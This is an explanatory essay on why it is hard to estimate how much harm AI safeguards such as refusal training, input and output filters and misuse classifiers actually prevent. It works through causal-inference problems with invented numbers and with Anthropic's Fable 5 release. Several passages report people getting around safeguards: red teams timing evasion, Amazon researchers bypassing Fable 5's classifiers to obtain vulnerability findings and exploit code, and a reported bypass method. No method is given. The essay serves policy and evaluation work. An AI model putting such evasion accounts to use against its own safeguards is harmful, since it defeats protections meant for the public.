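# Why it is hard to measure what AI safeguards prevent

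## What it means to identify a safeguard's effect

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from AI. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and reserve some systems for vetted customers. Governments can add legal duties. The effect of a safeguard is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. Decisions such as whether a filter is worth the legitimate requests it blocks by mistake, or whether a regulator should require one, depend on that difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, says that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited and that developers vary widely in how much information they share.

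Suppose a developer adds a filter that refuses requests for help with attacks on water utilities, and a year passes without such an attack. The filter may have worked, but it is also possible that nobody was planning an attack that year, or that the people planning one lacked the skill to carry it out even with help. An attack during the year would not show that the filter had failed, since there might have been three without it. To identify the filter's effect, the developer would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the filter if everything else had been the same.

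### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the two versions of the year as potential outcomes. For any unit (a person, a firm, a platform or a country), Y(1) is the harm that occurs with the safeguard and Y(0) is the harm that occurs without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative when the safeguard helps. The harm averted is the same number with the opposite sign. Huber (2019), in *An introduction to flexible methods for policy evaluation*, writes what an observer actually sees as

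Y = Y(1) · D + Y(0) · (1 − D),

where D is 1 for a unit with the safeguard and 0 for a unit without it. For the developer with the filter, D is 1, the second term drops out, and the data hold no trace of Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect.

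Holland described two ways around the problem, and both have counterparts in work on AI safeguards. The first assumes that conditions stay the same apart from the intervention. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on infers that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light had been flickering on its own. Engineers test a filter in this way when they send the same thousand stored prompts through the system with the filter on and then off. If the model is stable enough, the filter caused any difference in the results, but nobody can rerun a year of criminal activity with and without a safeguard. The second way estimates an average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], rather than the effect on a single unit, by comparing units that have the safeguard with control units that do not.

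If a safeguard is assigned at random, the groups with and without it are alike on average, and the difference in their average outcomes estimates its average effect. Without randomization, the groups may differ beforehand. For example, the platforms that attract the most misuse might be the first to install filters. If they have 30 incidents a year each, against 20 on platforms without filters, filters appear to add ten incidents. But if the filtered platforms would have had 50 incidents each without filters, the true effect on them is −20. The observed difference of +10 combines this effect with a selection bias of +30, the gap between the 50 incidents they would have had and the 20 on the unfiltered platforms. In Huber's notation, this bias is E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y | D=0], and its first term is again unobserved.

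The manager's claim is harder to check than an average effect because it concerns one particular year. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet on a coin toss. A player who stands to win $10,000 for a correct guess says heads and loses. Heads and tails are equally good guesses, so the average effect of the choice is zero, but on this toss tails would have won $10,000. Finding the effect in a particular case requires knowing how the two potential outcomes are related, which even a randomized experiment does not reveal. For most decisions about safeguards, the average effect is probably enough.

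### Identification and precision

A safeguard's effect is identified if unlimited data, combined with stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. Precision is how close an estimate from a limited sample is likely to be to that value. Suppose a developer switches a filter on for a random half of its accounts and finds three serious incidents in the filtered half and five in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, and data from more accounts or more months would make the estimate more precise. If the developer instead switches the filter on for every account on the same day, the additional data would measure harm with the filter more precisely but would give no information about harm without it. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) makes the general point that causal conclusions from observational data need assumptions that would remain necessary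 even with an infinite number of observations.

The data may not show which of the two problems an analyst has. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give an illustrative sample of four groups, in one of which all 15 people took the action under study. If people in that group had a 1% chance of going without it, the lack of anyone who did is bad luck. A group of 15 would contain no such person about 86% of the time, and a sample a hundred times larger would contain around 15 of them. If they had no chance of going without it, a larger sample would not help. The data look the same either way, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of how people came to take the action to tell the two cases apart.

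Laws often apply to everyone, which makes their effects impossible to identify without further assumptions. *Methodological Foundations of Modern Causal Inference in Social Science Research* (2024) uses the example of a state's rules on sports gambling and their effect on suicide risk. The rules cover every resident, so the analyst cannot observe what happens to residents without the rules. The same problem arises with a filter that covers every user of every model.

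One response is to settle for bounds, the lowest and highest values of an effect that the data and stated assumptions allow. Suppose eight attacks happen in a year when every model carries a filter, and that at most 100 attacks were feasible. Without the filters there would have been between 0 and 100 attacks, so the filters averted between −8 and 92. Assuming that filters never provoke an attack raises the lower bound to 0. Even a perfect record of the eight attacks would not narrow the range. Another response is to change the question, for example by restricting it to groups in which some people go without the safeguard. Zivich and colleagues point out that this requires at least one such group. Without one, the data identify only the average outcome under the conditions that actually occurred.

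### Three assumptions behind most estimates

Besides comparable groups, most causal estimates take three things for granted.

The safeguard must come in one well-defined version. Wang and colleagues cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic example that violates this condition, since a body mass index above 30 is not a single treatment that anyone could administer. For AI, "has a filter" can mean a keyword list at one company and a trained classifier updated daily at another.

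Identifying a safeguard's effect requires that one unit's safeguard not affect another unit's outcomes. Vaccines are the textbook exception, because one person's vaccination also protects the neighbors. With AI, a user refused by one company's chatbot may take the same request to a competitor's, so the first company's filter raises the misuse count at the second. Statisticians call such spillovers interference. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, show that when N units can affect one another, each has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two. With ten developers, each has 1,024 potential outcomes, only one of which can be observed.

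Finally, every unit must have some chance of having the safeguard and some chance of not having it, a condition called positivity. This condition fails when a developer trains refusals into its only public model, because no user has any chance of getting a version without them.

Identifying a safeguard's effect also requires measuring the outcome the same way with and without the safeguard. Wang and colleagues warn that a treatment may change how people measure or report an outcome as well as the outcome itself, and account monitoring plausibly does both. A developer that starts monitoring accounts will find misuse it previously missed, so recorded incidents can rise even if actual incidents fall.

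### From a blocked request to averted harm

Safeguards act at different points between a person's intention to misuse AI and the resulting damage. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to behave safely, monitor its use, control who has access, and run evaluations before release that inform the other four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds tools that operate after release across the wider AI ecosystem, such as those that detect AI-generated content. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* also includes measures taken after misuse has occurred, which limit the damage, such as by stopping the spread of deepfakes on social media, punish offenders, or compensate victims.

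A filter's effect depends on four outcomes in sequence: the filter blocks a request, the person fails at the task they wanted help with, that failure keeps them from attempting or completing an attack, and the harm the attack would have caused does not happen. Blocked requests are by far the easiest of these to count, but Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that the results of safeguard tests are often difficult to connect to real-world decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways of turning such results into estimates of the remaining risk.

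A filter can block many requests but prevent few attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year each ask an assistant for help with a particular kind of attack, and a filter blocks 95% of the requests. Of these people, 900 would fail at the task even with the assistant's full help. Of the 100 who could do it, 80 have another source that would serve them as well: a rival's assistant, their own training, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The other 20 depend on this assistant, and the filter stops 19 of them. Suppose also that one in ten people who complete the task carries out an attack, and that each attack does $2 million of damage.

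| Outcome over the year | Without the filter | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Tasks completed | 100 | 81 | 19% |
| Attacks completed | 10 | 8.1 | 19% |
| Damage | $20 million | $16.2 million | 19% |

If b is the share of requests that the filter blocks and s is the share of capable people with another source, the filter averts a proportion b(1 − s) of the attacks. With b fixed at 0.95, it averts 9.5 attacks a year when nobody has another source and about half an attack when 95% of capable people do. Improving the filter has little effect by comparison. With s at 80%, raising b from 95% to 99% averts 0.08 more attacks a year. The high failure rate affects the number of attacks averted but not the proportion. If all 1,000 people were capable of the task and 80% still had another source, blocking the same 950 requests would avert 19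 attacks instead of about two.

The calculation assumes that the filter stops capable people as often as everyone else, which favors the filter. If it stopped only half of the 20 capable people, it could still block 950 requests overall, but it would avert one attack. The calculation may also understate what safeguards prevent, because some of the 80 might give up after a refusal instead of looking elsewhere, and account monitoring might deter people who then never type a request. An uplift trial, a randomized experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task, can inform the step from requests to tasks, but is less useful for estimating what people go on to attempt.

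Clymer and colleagues work with a continuous version of this chain, in which safeguards cost an attacker time. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is

R = a · L · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts, L is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. A red team, whose members the developer pays to get around the safeguards, supplies an estimate of how many hours evasion takes. The model adds those hours to the time that a given chance of success requires. Some attackers run out of patience first, and the risk falls. The number of attempts stays fixed, so this version leaves out people whom the safeguards deter from trying at all.

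*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes models of cyberattacks that start from a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI. The models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at every step and the damage per success. Most of these inputs have to come from expert judgment. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on realized harm that can be linked directly to AI, which makes such models hard to validate. The models are useful for laying out assumptions so that others can dispute them, but their output is a forecast under those assumptions, and what would have happened without the safeguard remains unobserved.

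### Writing down the target effect

*What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article for quantitative researchers, argues that every study should precisely define the quantity it aims to estimate, independently of any statistical model. For a safeguard, this target effect has to specify the safeguard, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, the population and the period. The question "Does the filter work?" leaves out nearly all of that. A full version might be the change in the number of completed attacks on water utilities in the United States during 2027 if developer A runs its current filter on every account, compared with offering the same model unfiltered, while every other developer's safeguards stay the same.

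Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, but it is easy to leave that alternative unsaid. Clymer and colleagues consider situations with no assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the same assistant once safeguards are added. Suppose the expected annual damage is $10 million with no assistant, $30 million with the unguarded one and $15 million with the guarded one. What they call uplift is the risk that deployment adds, which is the $5 million difference between the guarded assistant and no assistant. The safeguards' effect is measured against the unguarded assistant instead, and comes to $15 million averted. A company could truthfully publish either figure. Safeguards can avert at most the $20 million that the unguarded assistant would add, unless they do something further, such as leading the police to an attacker.

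The clause about other developers matters just as much. Suppose that, of the 80 people in the original 100 who have another source, 50 could use a rival's assistant and 30 have an open-weight model or their own expertise. Suppose also that anyone who can get past one company's filter can get past them all. Compared with no filters anywhere, Developer A's filter alone prevents 1.9 attacks, while filters at all developers prevent 6.65, because 70 people now depend on some company's assistant and 95% of them can't get past the filters.

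*The Conflict Graph Design* (2024) draws the same distinction in general terms, between the effect of treating everyone rather than no one and the effect of treating one unit while all others go untreated. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) notes that the all-or-none effect would equal the ordinary average effect if units did not affect each other. Here they do, so a regulator cannot infer what a general requirement would achieve from a sound estimate for one developer.

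Developer A's share of the total is also ambiguous. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) splits a total effect into a direct part and a spillover part, and there are two ways to make the split. In the example, if A adds its filter first, it averts 1.9 attacks, and the rivals' filters then avert another 4.75. If the rivals add their filters first, those avert nothing at first because everyone they refuse can use A's assistant, and A's filter then averts all 6.65. The value of A's filter depends on what its rivals are doing, so the definition of the target effect has to specify that.

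### Four obstacles

A safeguard often reaches everyone at once, which leaves no control group and so violates the positivity assumption. Before-and-after comparisons can then confuse the safeguard's effect with that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the release of a stronger model in the same month. Misuse also moves between developers and open-weight models, which violates the assumption of no spillovers. A filter can therefore look effective at the company that runs it while total harm hardly changes, because the misuse has moved elsewhere.

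The worst harms are rare and badly recorded, which makes the last outcome in the chain hard to measure. Analysts therefore often use surrogate outcomes, which are frequent events, such as blocked requests, that stand in for the harm itself. Waiting for better data is not acceptable when the harm is severe enough, a point that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes about choosing mitigations. Lastly, adversaries change their methods in response to a safeguard and developers patch it in reply, so the filter used in December may have little in common with the one used in January. This undermines the assumption that the safeguard has one well-defined version, as well as any surrogate outcome that analysts calibrated on earlier attacks.

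## Finding a comparison when a safeguard reaches everyone at once

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch on a filter for every user in the world in a day. No control units remain, and the only record of harm without the filter comes from earlier dates. That leaves a comparison of harm before and after the change:

Y_after(1) − Y_before(0) = [Y_after(1) − Y_after(0)] + [Y_after(0) − Y_before(0)].

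The change in harm after a filter is introduced is the sum of the filter's effect and the change that would have happened anyway. An analyst who attributes the whole change to the filter is assuming that harm would otherwise have stayed the same.

Suppose recorded cyberattacks fall from 100 in the month before a filter is introduced to 90 in the month after, so the filter appears to have prevented ten. If a stronger model came out that month and attacks would have risen to 130 without the filter, the filter prevented 40. If the police broke up a large criminal group that month and attacks would have fallen to 80 without the filter, the filter added ten. Events like these are called common shocks because they affect everyone at the same time. Data from many countries would not separate their effects from the filter's, because every country would have experienced both.

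### Safeguards that arrive with a new model

The comparison is even harder when the safeguard and the shock are parts of the same product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage, so it launched the model with new classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also cover distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the older model.

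Until then, only a handful of organizations could use a model of this class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public went from having no such model to having one with safeguards, and Fable 5 was never in general use without them.

In the earlier example, damage is $10 million a year without the model, $30 million with it unguarded and $15 million with it guarded. Even with no other shocks, a before-and-after comparison would show annual damage rising by $5 million when the safeguards arrived, and the $30 million would not appear in the data.

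Anthropic had made strong safeguards a condition of general release, so it is also unclear what the safeguards should be compared with. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the alternative to the broad classifier as holding the model back for weeks or months. In the example, the safeguards avert $15 million of damage a year compared with an unguarded release. Compared with a three-month delay, they add about $1.25 million in total, because they allowed the model out sooner and the guarded model adds $5 million of damage a year.

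The launch also changed what Anthropic could detect. The company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to catch attacks that spread across many requests. Recorded misuse could therefore rise even if actual misuse did not. The company later bundled changes again. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on September 1 it released the upgraded Fable 5.1, cut costs for some users and adjusted its safety interventions in one announcement.

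In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. The tests are better evidence that the classifiers block requests than that they prevent attacks.

### Forecasting harm without the safeguard

When every unit has the safeguard, an analyst can try to predict what each would have experienced without it from that unit's own history. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, developed a method of this kind for policies that reach everyone. For each of n units they forecast the untreated outcome, subtract the forecast from what actually happened, and average the differences:

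estimated effect = (1/n) Σ [Y_i,τ+h − Ŷ_i,τ+h(0)].

Here τ is the last period before the policy, h is the number of periods since then, and the hat marks a forecast. The individual forecasts can be poor as long as their errors average zero. If the forecast is ten too high for one country and ten too low for another, the two errors cancel.

Whether the errors average zero depends on how harm would have developed without the safeguard. If harm would have fluctuated around a fixed level, or wandered with no tendency to rise or fall, any weighted average of past values works as a forecast, as long as the weights sum to one. If harm was following a steady trend, the forecast has to include a trend at least as complex as the real one. In a simulation by Botosaru and colleagues, the outcome rose by one unit per period. Forecasting from the average of five earlier periods biased the estimated effect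 by 3 units. Fitting a straight line to the same periods removed nearly all of the bias but raised the standard error from 0.034 to 0.044.

Suppose the average country records 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 incidents in the five months before a worldwide filter starts, and 27 in the month after. If the analyst predicts that month from the average of the earlier months, which is 24, the filter appears to have added three incidents. If the analyst extends a straight line through the earlier months, the prediction is 30, and the filter appears to have averted three. Botosaru and colleagues suggest a placebo check, in which the analyst pretends that the policy began earlier than it did. Here, the analyst could treat the fifth month as the first with the filter and predict it from the first four. The average predicts 23 incidents, five too few, while the line predicts exactly 28, so the analyst should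 prefer the line.

Now suppose that a stronger model came out on the same day as the filter and would have added another five incidents per country. The counterfactual is then 35, and the filter averted eight. The placebo check cannot detect this, because the first five months look the same with or without the coming release. Botosaru and colleagues' basic method assumes that no common shock occurs after the policy starts unless the earlier data could have predicted it. For misuse, releases of stronger AI models are probably the most important shocks of this kind, and their timing and size are hard to infer from a few months of incident counts.

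One of their applications shows that the method can work. They estimated how no-fault divorce laws affected suicide among women in 36 US states without using a control group. They found a statistically insignificant decrease, in line with earlier studies that did use a control group. But those states adopted their laws at different times between 1969 and 1985. A shock in any one year therefore came at different times relative to the states' own laws, so shocks could partly cancel out in the average. A filter that starts worldwide on a single date lacks this advantage.

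Botosaru and colleagues also sketch a way to relax the assumption. If some other outcome responds to the shock but not to the policy, an analyst can estimate the shock from that outcome and subtract it. For a filter on hacking requests, that outcome might be romance scams written with AI, which a stronger model could also make easier. The analyst would need to know how much the new model increases scams relative to hacking, and to assume that people the filter stops do not turn to scams instead.

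None of this isolates the effect of safeguards released together with their model. The trend before June 9 predicts how much harm would have occurred without Fable 5. Even if that forecast were perfect, subtracting it from actual harm would give only the combined effect of the model and its safeguards.

### Comparing heavily and lightly exposed countries

A safeguard that covers every country can prevent more harm where 60% of people use AI than where 20% do. If harm falls more in the country with heavier use, the difference seems to be evidence that the safeguard works.

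A simple model makes the logic explicit. Let harm in country i and period t be

Y_it = a_i + b_t + βE_iS_t + γS_t.

The term a_i is country i's usual level of harm, and b_t is the period effect, which covers everything that changes harm equally in all countries. E_i is the share of people in country i who use AI, and S_t is 0 before the safeguard and 1 after it. The safeguard's effect in country i is βE_i + γ, where βE_i grows with the country's AI use and γ is the same everywhere.

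Taking the change from before to after removes a_i:

ΔY_i = Δb + γ + βE_i.

Subtracting one country's change from another's removes Δb and γ as well, and leaves β times the difference in AI use. Suppose harm falls by 8 in the country with 60% use and by 4 in the country with 20%. Then β = (−8 + 4) / (0.6 − 0.2) = −10. This accounts for a fall of 6 in the first country and 2 in the second, leaving a fall of 2 in each. That remainder, Δb + γ, could be the common part of the safeguard's effect, a change that would have happened anyway, or any mixture of the two that adds up to −2.

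| Change in harm without the safeguard (Δb) | Common part of the effect (γ) | Total effect at 60% use | Total effect at 20% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2 | −4 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| +3 | −5 | −11 | −7 |

All four rows fit the data exactly. Adding countries would make the estimate of β more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct, so this is a failure of identification. Economists call it the missing intercept problem. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains the name using a line fitted through the units. Comparing the units gives the slope of the line, but any shift that moves all of them together becomes part of the intercept. A common shortcut is to multiply β by average AI use, here 40%, and report an average effect of −4, which assumes that γ is zero.

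For AI misuse, that assumption seems doubtful because attackers often live in one country and attack people in another. A country with few AI users still benefits when a filter stops criminals abroad. In the extreme case, attackers choose targets without regard to local AI use, and the safeguard reduces harm by the same amount everywhere. Then β is zero, and a comparison of countries would show no effect even though the safeguard worked.

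Economists have found ways to recover the intercept in their own field. In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf (2021) studies shocks to private spending, such as the US tax rebates of 2008, and sets out conditions under which the economy adjusts to extra private spending exactly as it does to extra government spending. When those conditions hold, economists can use historical evidence on the total effect of government spending to estimate the part of the effect that comparisons between households or regions miss. Wolf finds that this part is close to zero if a dollar of government spending raises output by about a dollar. An equivalent for AI is hard to think of, because it would require an earlier event with a known worldwide effect on misuse and a good argument that the safeguard works through the same channels.

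*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a statistical method that estimates common and unit-specific effects together and can use changes over time as well as differences between units. But in the models that *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) examines, halving the error in an estimated common response takes four times as many time periods, however many units there are. Those models also rely on recurring shocks, whereas a developer that switches on a filter once and leaves it on provides only one event to learn from.

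Without an estimate of γ, an analyst can still bound the harm averted by making assumptions about the trend. If harm would not have fallen on its own, Δb is at least 0, and the safeguard averted at least 8 in the heavy-use country and 4 in the other. If the analyst also assumes that harm would have risen by no more than 3, the ranges are 8 to 11 and 4 to 7. The first assumption could be wrong even though AI is becoming more capable, because defenders use the same models as attackers. Anthropic gave its most capable models to selected organizations so that they could secure critical software, and that work might have reduced successful attacks over the same months. The data cannot justify the assumed trend, so anyone judging such an estimate should ask for the reasons behind it.

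### When rising capability follows AI use

Stronger AI may raise harm most in the countries where people use AI most, rather than equally in all countries as we have assumed so far. If so, the estimate of β is wrong too.

*Randomly Assigned First Differences?* (2024) gives a decomposition that shows why. Here, the change in a country's harm is the sum of the change unrelated to AI, the growth in AI use multiplied by the new harm per unit of use, and the change in harm per unit of use multiplied by the country's starting use. If AI use stays constant, the second term is zero. A stronger model raises harm per unit of use, and a safeguard lowers it. Both effects are multiplied by starting use, so comparing countries with heavy and light use recovers only the sum of the two effects.

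In the example, suppose that a stronger model would have added 5 units of harm per unit of AI use, which is 3 units in the heavy-use country and 1 in the other. The estimate of −10 is then the sum of a true β of −15 and the 5 added by the new model. If γ is zero, the safeguard averted 9 units of harm in the heavy-use country and 3 in the other, but the naive calculation gives 6 and 2. If attackers' tools had been getting weaker where AI use was high, the naive calculation would have overstated the harm averted.

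Earlier data can help if the gap between countries was widening steadily. If harm had been rising by 2 more per period in the heavy-use country than in the other, the analyst could attribute 5 units per unit of use to the trend (2 divided by 0.4) and correct β to −15. Like forecasting, this assumes that the trend would have continued at the same pace. That assumption is weakest in the month of a major release.

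A more flexible approach allows common shocks to affect each unit differently. Bai and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*, estimate the shocks from a control group and then estimate each treated unit's sensitivity to them from its behavior over time. The method doesn't require countries to follow parallel paths, and it works even for a single treated unit. In their applications, to tobacco control in California and German reunification, there were other states or countries that had not experienced the policy. A worldwide safeguard leaves no such group. Bai and Wang also show that the analysis needs more data or further restrictions if the policy may change the common shocks. AI safeguards can change them, since a developer may release a stronger model only because it has a safeguard for it.

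### Older models and late adopters

Older models without the safeguard are another possible comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has no classifiers that block cybersecurity requests, so an analyst could compare its misuse with that of Fable 5. This comparison assumes that the two models would attract and enable similar misuse if neither had safeguards. That assumption is unlikely to hold in general because the models differ greatly in capability.

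An older model might stand in for a new model without safeguards on particular tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example from June 2026, when researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. An older model is therefore a reasonable comparison for tasks like these, but a safeguard on Fable 5 prevents little harm there because an attacker could use the older model instead. The safeguard matters most for tasks that only the new model can do, and older models provide no comparison for those.

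Developers also tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity exchanges to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does, but Anthropic had also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. If Fable 5 had more misuse than Opus 5, that would not show that stricter safeguards fail. The same selection bias arises when platforms install filters because they attract the most misuse.

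Developers that adopt a similar safeguard later are a more promising comparison. Suppose developer A adds a filter in March and developer B adds a similar one in June. Between February and April, monthly misuse falls from 40 to 30 incidents at A and rises from 20 to 26 at B. The standard calculation, difference-in-differences, subtracts B's change from A's and gives an effect of −16 incidents a month. It assumes that A's misuse would also have risen by 6 without the filter. If A released a stronger model along with its filter, and misuse would have risen by 15 instead of 6 without the filter, the effect is −25.

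Botosaru and colleagues adapt their method to this situation by forecasting both groups and subtracting the control group's average forecast error from the treated group's. The forecasts can be wrong, as long as they are off by the same average amount in both groups. A shock that hits A and B equally cancels out, and the method allows the two developers to have had different trends beforehand. The estimate is still distorted if A alone releases a new model, or if people whom A refuses go to B and change B's count. The comparison also ends in June, when B adds its own filter.

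### Regional blocks, account tiers and delayed releases

Safeguards rarely reach everyone at once. Governments block products in some regions, companies offer different access to different accounts, and releases reach some platforms late. If a country goes without the safeguard for a while but experiences the same shocks, its change in harm is an estimate of Δb, which the comparison of heavy and light users lacks.

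Suppose a third country receives the safeguard a month after the two countries whose harm fell by 8 and by 4. If harm in the third country rises by 1 during that month, Δb is 1 and γ is −3, so the safeguard averted 9 in the heavy-use country and 5 in the light-use one. One late country is enough in principle, but with only one, a local event could be mistaken for the common trend.

Fable 5's first weeks show how such variation can fail to appear. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order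 might have left one large group without access and another with it, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

The shutdown removed both Fable 5 and its safeguards for more than two weeks. In the earlier example, comparing that period with the ones before and after it could at best reveal the difference between $10 million and $15 million a year, but not the $30 million for an unguarded model. The periods before and after also differed from each other, because Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases.

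Differences in access between accounts have the same limitation. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in several subscription plans only until June 22 and to charge for usage after that. When the model returned in July, customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms got access later than users of Anthropic's own products. This variation could help estimate the effect of access to Fable 5, but it cannot isolate the effect of the safeguards, because everyone who had access also had the safeguards.

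Mythos 5 comes closer to providing a control group, because it is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. But Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners, initially cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, so a low rate of misuse among them would mostly reflect the vetting. Using them as a control group would mean assuming that the general public would behave the same way, and Anthropic restricted access because it did not believe the public would.

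In August, Anthropic also loosened the biology classifier on Fable 5 itself. In the company's testing, the change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. It reached users across Anthropic's products, so it again allows only a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic designed the change to let through benign requests while still blocking harmful and dual-use research. If harm stayed the same afterward, that would show at most that the extra blocking had been unnecessary, and it would show little about the effect of removing the classifier altogether.

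A longer delay that left some countries with the same model but without the safeguard would be much more useful. Regional blocks sometimes take effect, as they did for xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026, and developers could stagger introductions to allow a comparison. The delay has to be long enough for differences in harm to appear. A country with 60 recorded incidents a month would have about ten in five days, and chance alone often moves a count of that size by three or more. A delay of several months would reduce this problem, but it would leave people without protection for longer.

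Even with a long delay, the comparison measures the full effect only if the late country doesn't benefit from the safeguard's use in other countries. In the example, the late country's harm rose by 1. Suppose it would have risen by 3 if filters abroad had not stopped some of the criminals who attack people there. Then Δb is 3, γ is −5, and the safeguard averted 11 in the heavy-use country instead of the 9 that the comparison gives.

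## Accounting for spillovers between developers and open-weight models

Spillovers between developers often make a safeguard look more effective than it is, because blocked misuse moves to competitors and open-weight models. Spillovers between countries can make a safeguard look less effective than it is.

### Displaced misuse

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month at some kind of misuse on developer A's assistant, 1,000 on developer B's and 500 on open-weight models. A adds a filter that blocks every attempt on its assistant. Of those 1,000 attempts, 600 move to B, 150 move to open-weight models and 250 stop. If nothing else changes, total attempts fall from 2,500 to 2,250 a month, so the filter's net effect is −250.

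A's own records show a fall of 1,000, which is four times the net effect. Using B as a control unit makes the error larger. B's count rises from 1,000 to 1,600, and difference-in-differences subtracts that rise from A's change:

(0 − 1,000) − (1,600 − 1,000) = −1,600.

The filter caused B's rise of 600, but the calculation uses that rise to estimate how much A's misuse would have grown without the filter. Each attempt that moved to B therefore counts twice, once when it leaves A and again when it reaches B. The estimated reduction is larger than the number of attempts A had to begin with. That should make an analyst suspect displacement, although rapid growth in misuse everywhere could produce the same result.

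More generally, let N be the number of attempts that A blocks, m_B the share that moves to B and m_O the share that moves to open-weight models. Then

net effect = −N(1 − m_B − m_O), and A against B = −N(1 + m_B).

As more misuse moves to B, the true reduction shrinks and the estimated reduction grows, so the comparison most overstates the effect of filters that prevent little misuse.

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove a general version of this result. If the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, difference-in-differences equals τ₁ − τ₀, where τ₁ is the policy's total effect on the treated group and τ₀ is its spillover onto the controls. Here τ₁ is −1,000 and τ₀ is +600, but the estimate alone is not enough to determine either value.

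They apply the result to a study of fast-food restaurants by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighboring Pennsylvania did not. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalents in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in eastern Pennsylvania, which gives an estimated gain of 2.75. Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If Pennsylvanians crossed the border for better pay and left restaurants in their own state short of workers, the wage rise caused part of that fall. It could even have reduced employment in both states, provided the reduction was larger in Pennsylvania. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) credits the statistician Michael Sobel with showing in 2006 that such a comparison can make a policy look beneficial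 when it harms both groups.

### When a rival copies the safeguard

Competitors may also copy a safeguard, which pushes the estimate toward zero. Suppose B installs the same filter as A in the same month, so both counts fall to zero. With neither assistant available, 800 of the 2,000 blocked attempts move to open-weight models and 1,200 stop. Comparing A with B shows no effect, because both counts changed by the same amount.

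| Attempts per month | Before | A filters alone | A filters and B copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer B | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Open-weight models | 500 | 650 | 1,300 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1,300 |
| True change in total | | −250 | −1,200 |
| Estimate from A's own count | | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Estimate from A against B | | −1,600 | 0 |
| Estimate from A against open-weight models | | −1,150 | −1,800 |

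How much of the 1,200 is due to A's filter depends on why B added its own. If B only followed A's example, the market would have had no filters without A's, so A's filter prevented all 1,200 attempts. If B was going to add its filter that month anyway, only B would have had a filter without A's. Because A and B are alike in this example, there would then have been 2,250 attempts. A's filter reduced that to 1,300, preventing 950 attempts.

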